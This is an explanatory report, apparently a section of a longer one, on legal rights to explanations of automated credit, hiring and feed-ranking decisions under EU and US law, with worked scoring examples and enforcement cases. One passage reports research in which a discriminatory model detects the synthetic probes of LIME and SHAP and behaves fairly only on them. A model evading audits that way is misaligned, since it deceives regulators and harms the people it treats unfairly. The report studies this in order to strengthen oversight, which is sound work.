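In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would reword Article 22 to say when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Operators could also refuse access requests made for purposes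 other than protecting the requester's data. The proposal would keep the words "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the change to access requests might give a lender grounds to refuse a request from an applicant who mainly wants evidence for a dispute over money.

### Credit, jobs and Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, a person can also ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention the system's inner workings or its goal.

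Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. This should help many rejected job applicants.

Article 86 may do less for borrowers. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides it. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and ask for a review. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A sole trader who wants a business loan is not a consumer under the directive,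 so Article 86 might still apply.

The same directive comes closest to regulating the lender's goal. It requires the lender to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. But it doesn't require the lender to accept someone with a 77 per cent chance of repaying, or to disclose what it earns from the people it accepts.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),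 a timeline updated in October 2026, lists both that date and a general starting date of 2 August 2026.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026, which, read literally, includes Article 86. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so an operator could argue that no credit or hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right to an explanation until then. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in the Act's annex, but a court could reasonably go either way.

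### News feeds and advertisements

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state the "main parameters" of those systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing those parameters. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance.

Giving reasons for the relative importance of ranking factors could bring an operator close to explaining its objective. To explain why its published weights favoured replies over likes, Twitter would have had to say what it hoped to gain from replies. But a platform can also say that it ranks posts by what users are likely to find relevant, which fits almost any goal. The explanation covers the system as a whole, so a user still won't learn why a particular post came first.

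Article 26 requires each advertisement to give direct access to information about the main parameters that determined who sees it. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and explain the design and logic of their algorithms to regulators on request. A regulator can therefore learn much more about the ranking than a user can. The Commission's first fine under the Act, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. It didn't test how specific a platform's account of its ranking must be.

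### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

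The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give their actual reasons for denying credit. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find it puzzling. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

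To choose the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The commentary accepts both methods. Suppose the people who only just passed the lender's test had an average income of 44,000 euros, a debt ratio of 10 per cent and two years at the same address, for a score of exactly 2.2. The refused applicant's points fall short as follows:

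| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Years at address | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The lender can lawfully put either income or debt first. The second comparison is more useful to the applicant because its figures add up to the 1.0 they were missing. It also leaves out the address, which did not distinguish the applicant from people who got the loan. But the applicant would see only a list of factors and wouldn't know which comparison the lender had used.

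The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer credit, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. In its view, a lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal can't lawfully use the model, and ticking the nearest item on a sample form isn't enough if that item is inaccurate. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue less guidance in future, so such circulars are a poor guide to what it will now enforce. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies to a lender that uses a neural network.

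### What the refused applicant would learn

The table applies the credit rules to the lender. Several entries are interpretations, because the European laws don't say exactly what an explanation must contain.

| Rule | What it requires | Attributions | Cut-off of 2.2 | Profit calculation behind the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Mechanism in outline, and reasons | Probably in words, or a counterfactual instead | Possibly, as a principle the lender applied | No, only a general purpose |
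| Consumer Credit Directive | Mechanism in outline, and reasons | Probably in words | Possibly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | Reasons, and the system's role | Probably the largest ones | Possibly, as a main element of the decision | No |
| US Regulation B | Reasons | Names of the leading factors, without figures | No | No |

None of these rules clearly entitles the applicant to learn that the lender bases the cut-off on the ratio of its loss on a default to its profit on a repaid loan. A European applicant could argue that this ratio is one of the principles the lender "actually applied". The lender would reply that the ratio concerns its own business, not the applicant's data, and would probably also claim that it is a trade secret. A court might then examine the figures without showing them to the applicant.

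The applicant's position is even weaker when a separate company calculates the score, as Dun & Bradstreet did. That company can explain how it reached the score but may not know the cut-off, let alone the profit calculation behind it.

### Do technical explanations meet the standard?

Górski argues that a list of weights or attributions usually lets a bank claim that it has complied with the law without making the customer any better able to respond to the decision. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction". Explanation methods were built for developers who want to improve a model. In earlier studies, lawyers struggled to make sense of the output of LIME and similar methods, although they work with reasons and evidence every day.

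Górski's alternative is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it to others. A judge has to give the facts, the applicable law and an argument connecting them, and can't simply cite an expert witness's conclusion. Górski wants banks to meet the same standard when they rely on a score. European data protection authorities move toward this standard in their guidelines by asking why an operator considers each category of data relevant.

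The weakness of this proposal is that a well-argued letter can justify a refusal on grounds that played no part in it. Górski even suggests that language models could write such letters, constrained by logical rules. Under the 2025 judgment, the lender would also have to give the grounds it applied. It could meet both requirements by first establishing which factors affected the decision and then justifying their use. For the lender's formula, that might mean explaining why two years at one address is relevant to repayment.

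Two other works from 2026 are more optimistic about technical methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* scores methods from 1 to 5 on properties it derives from the Act. For Article 86, SHAP is among the best on faithfulness and robustness, while decision trees and anchors (a method that produces if-then rules) do best on simplicity. An operator that wanted all three would have to combine methods or accept a weakness. The scores also describe methods in general, so SHAP's robustness score doesn't guarantee that a particular borrower's leading reason will stay the same when the lender runs SHAP again.

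*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain-language card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation does and doesn't support. The card's claims are based on mathematical guarantees, and one of the two worked examples covers counterfactuals for loans. The lender's card could state that any income above 60,000 euros would also have been enough, with everything else unchanged, but that this doesn't mean the applicant's debt was unimportant. Such a card would correct the most likely misreading with little effort.

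A card can't protect anyone from a dishonest operator. Dylan Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that a discriminatory model can evade LIME and SHAP by recognising the artificial cases these methods feed it and treating those cases fairly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness therefore proves only that someone generated one. An authority that suspects discrimination would need to examine the model's decisions about real people.

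### Enforcement

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that it would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, made in 2020 according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

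Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent ban. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two violations between 2018 and 2022: making these decisions with no human involved, and telling drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed the fine, but there is no final ruling yet.

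The case shows that automating a decision unlawfully can be very expensive, but it reveals little about how good an explanation has to be. A much smaller case is more relevant to the refused applicant. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after its algorithm rejected a customer's online credit card application. The customer, who had a good credit score and a high regular income, asked why. The bank described its scoring procedure only in general terms and wouldn't say what had counted against him. The authority held that the bank should have told him which data and factors it had used and the criteria for refusing him in particular.
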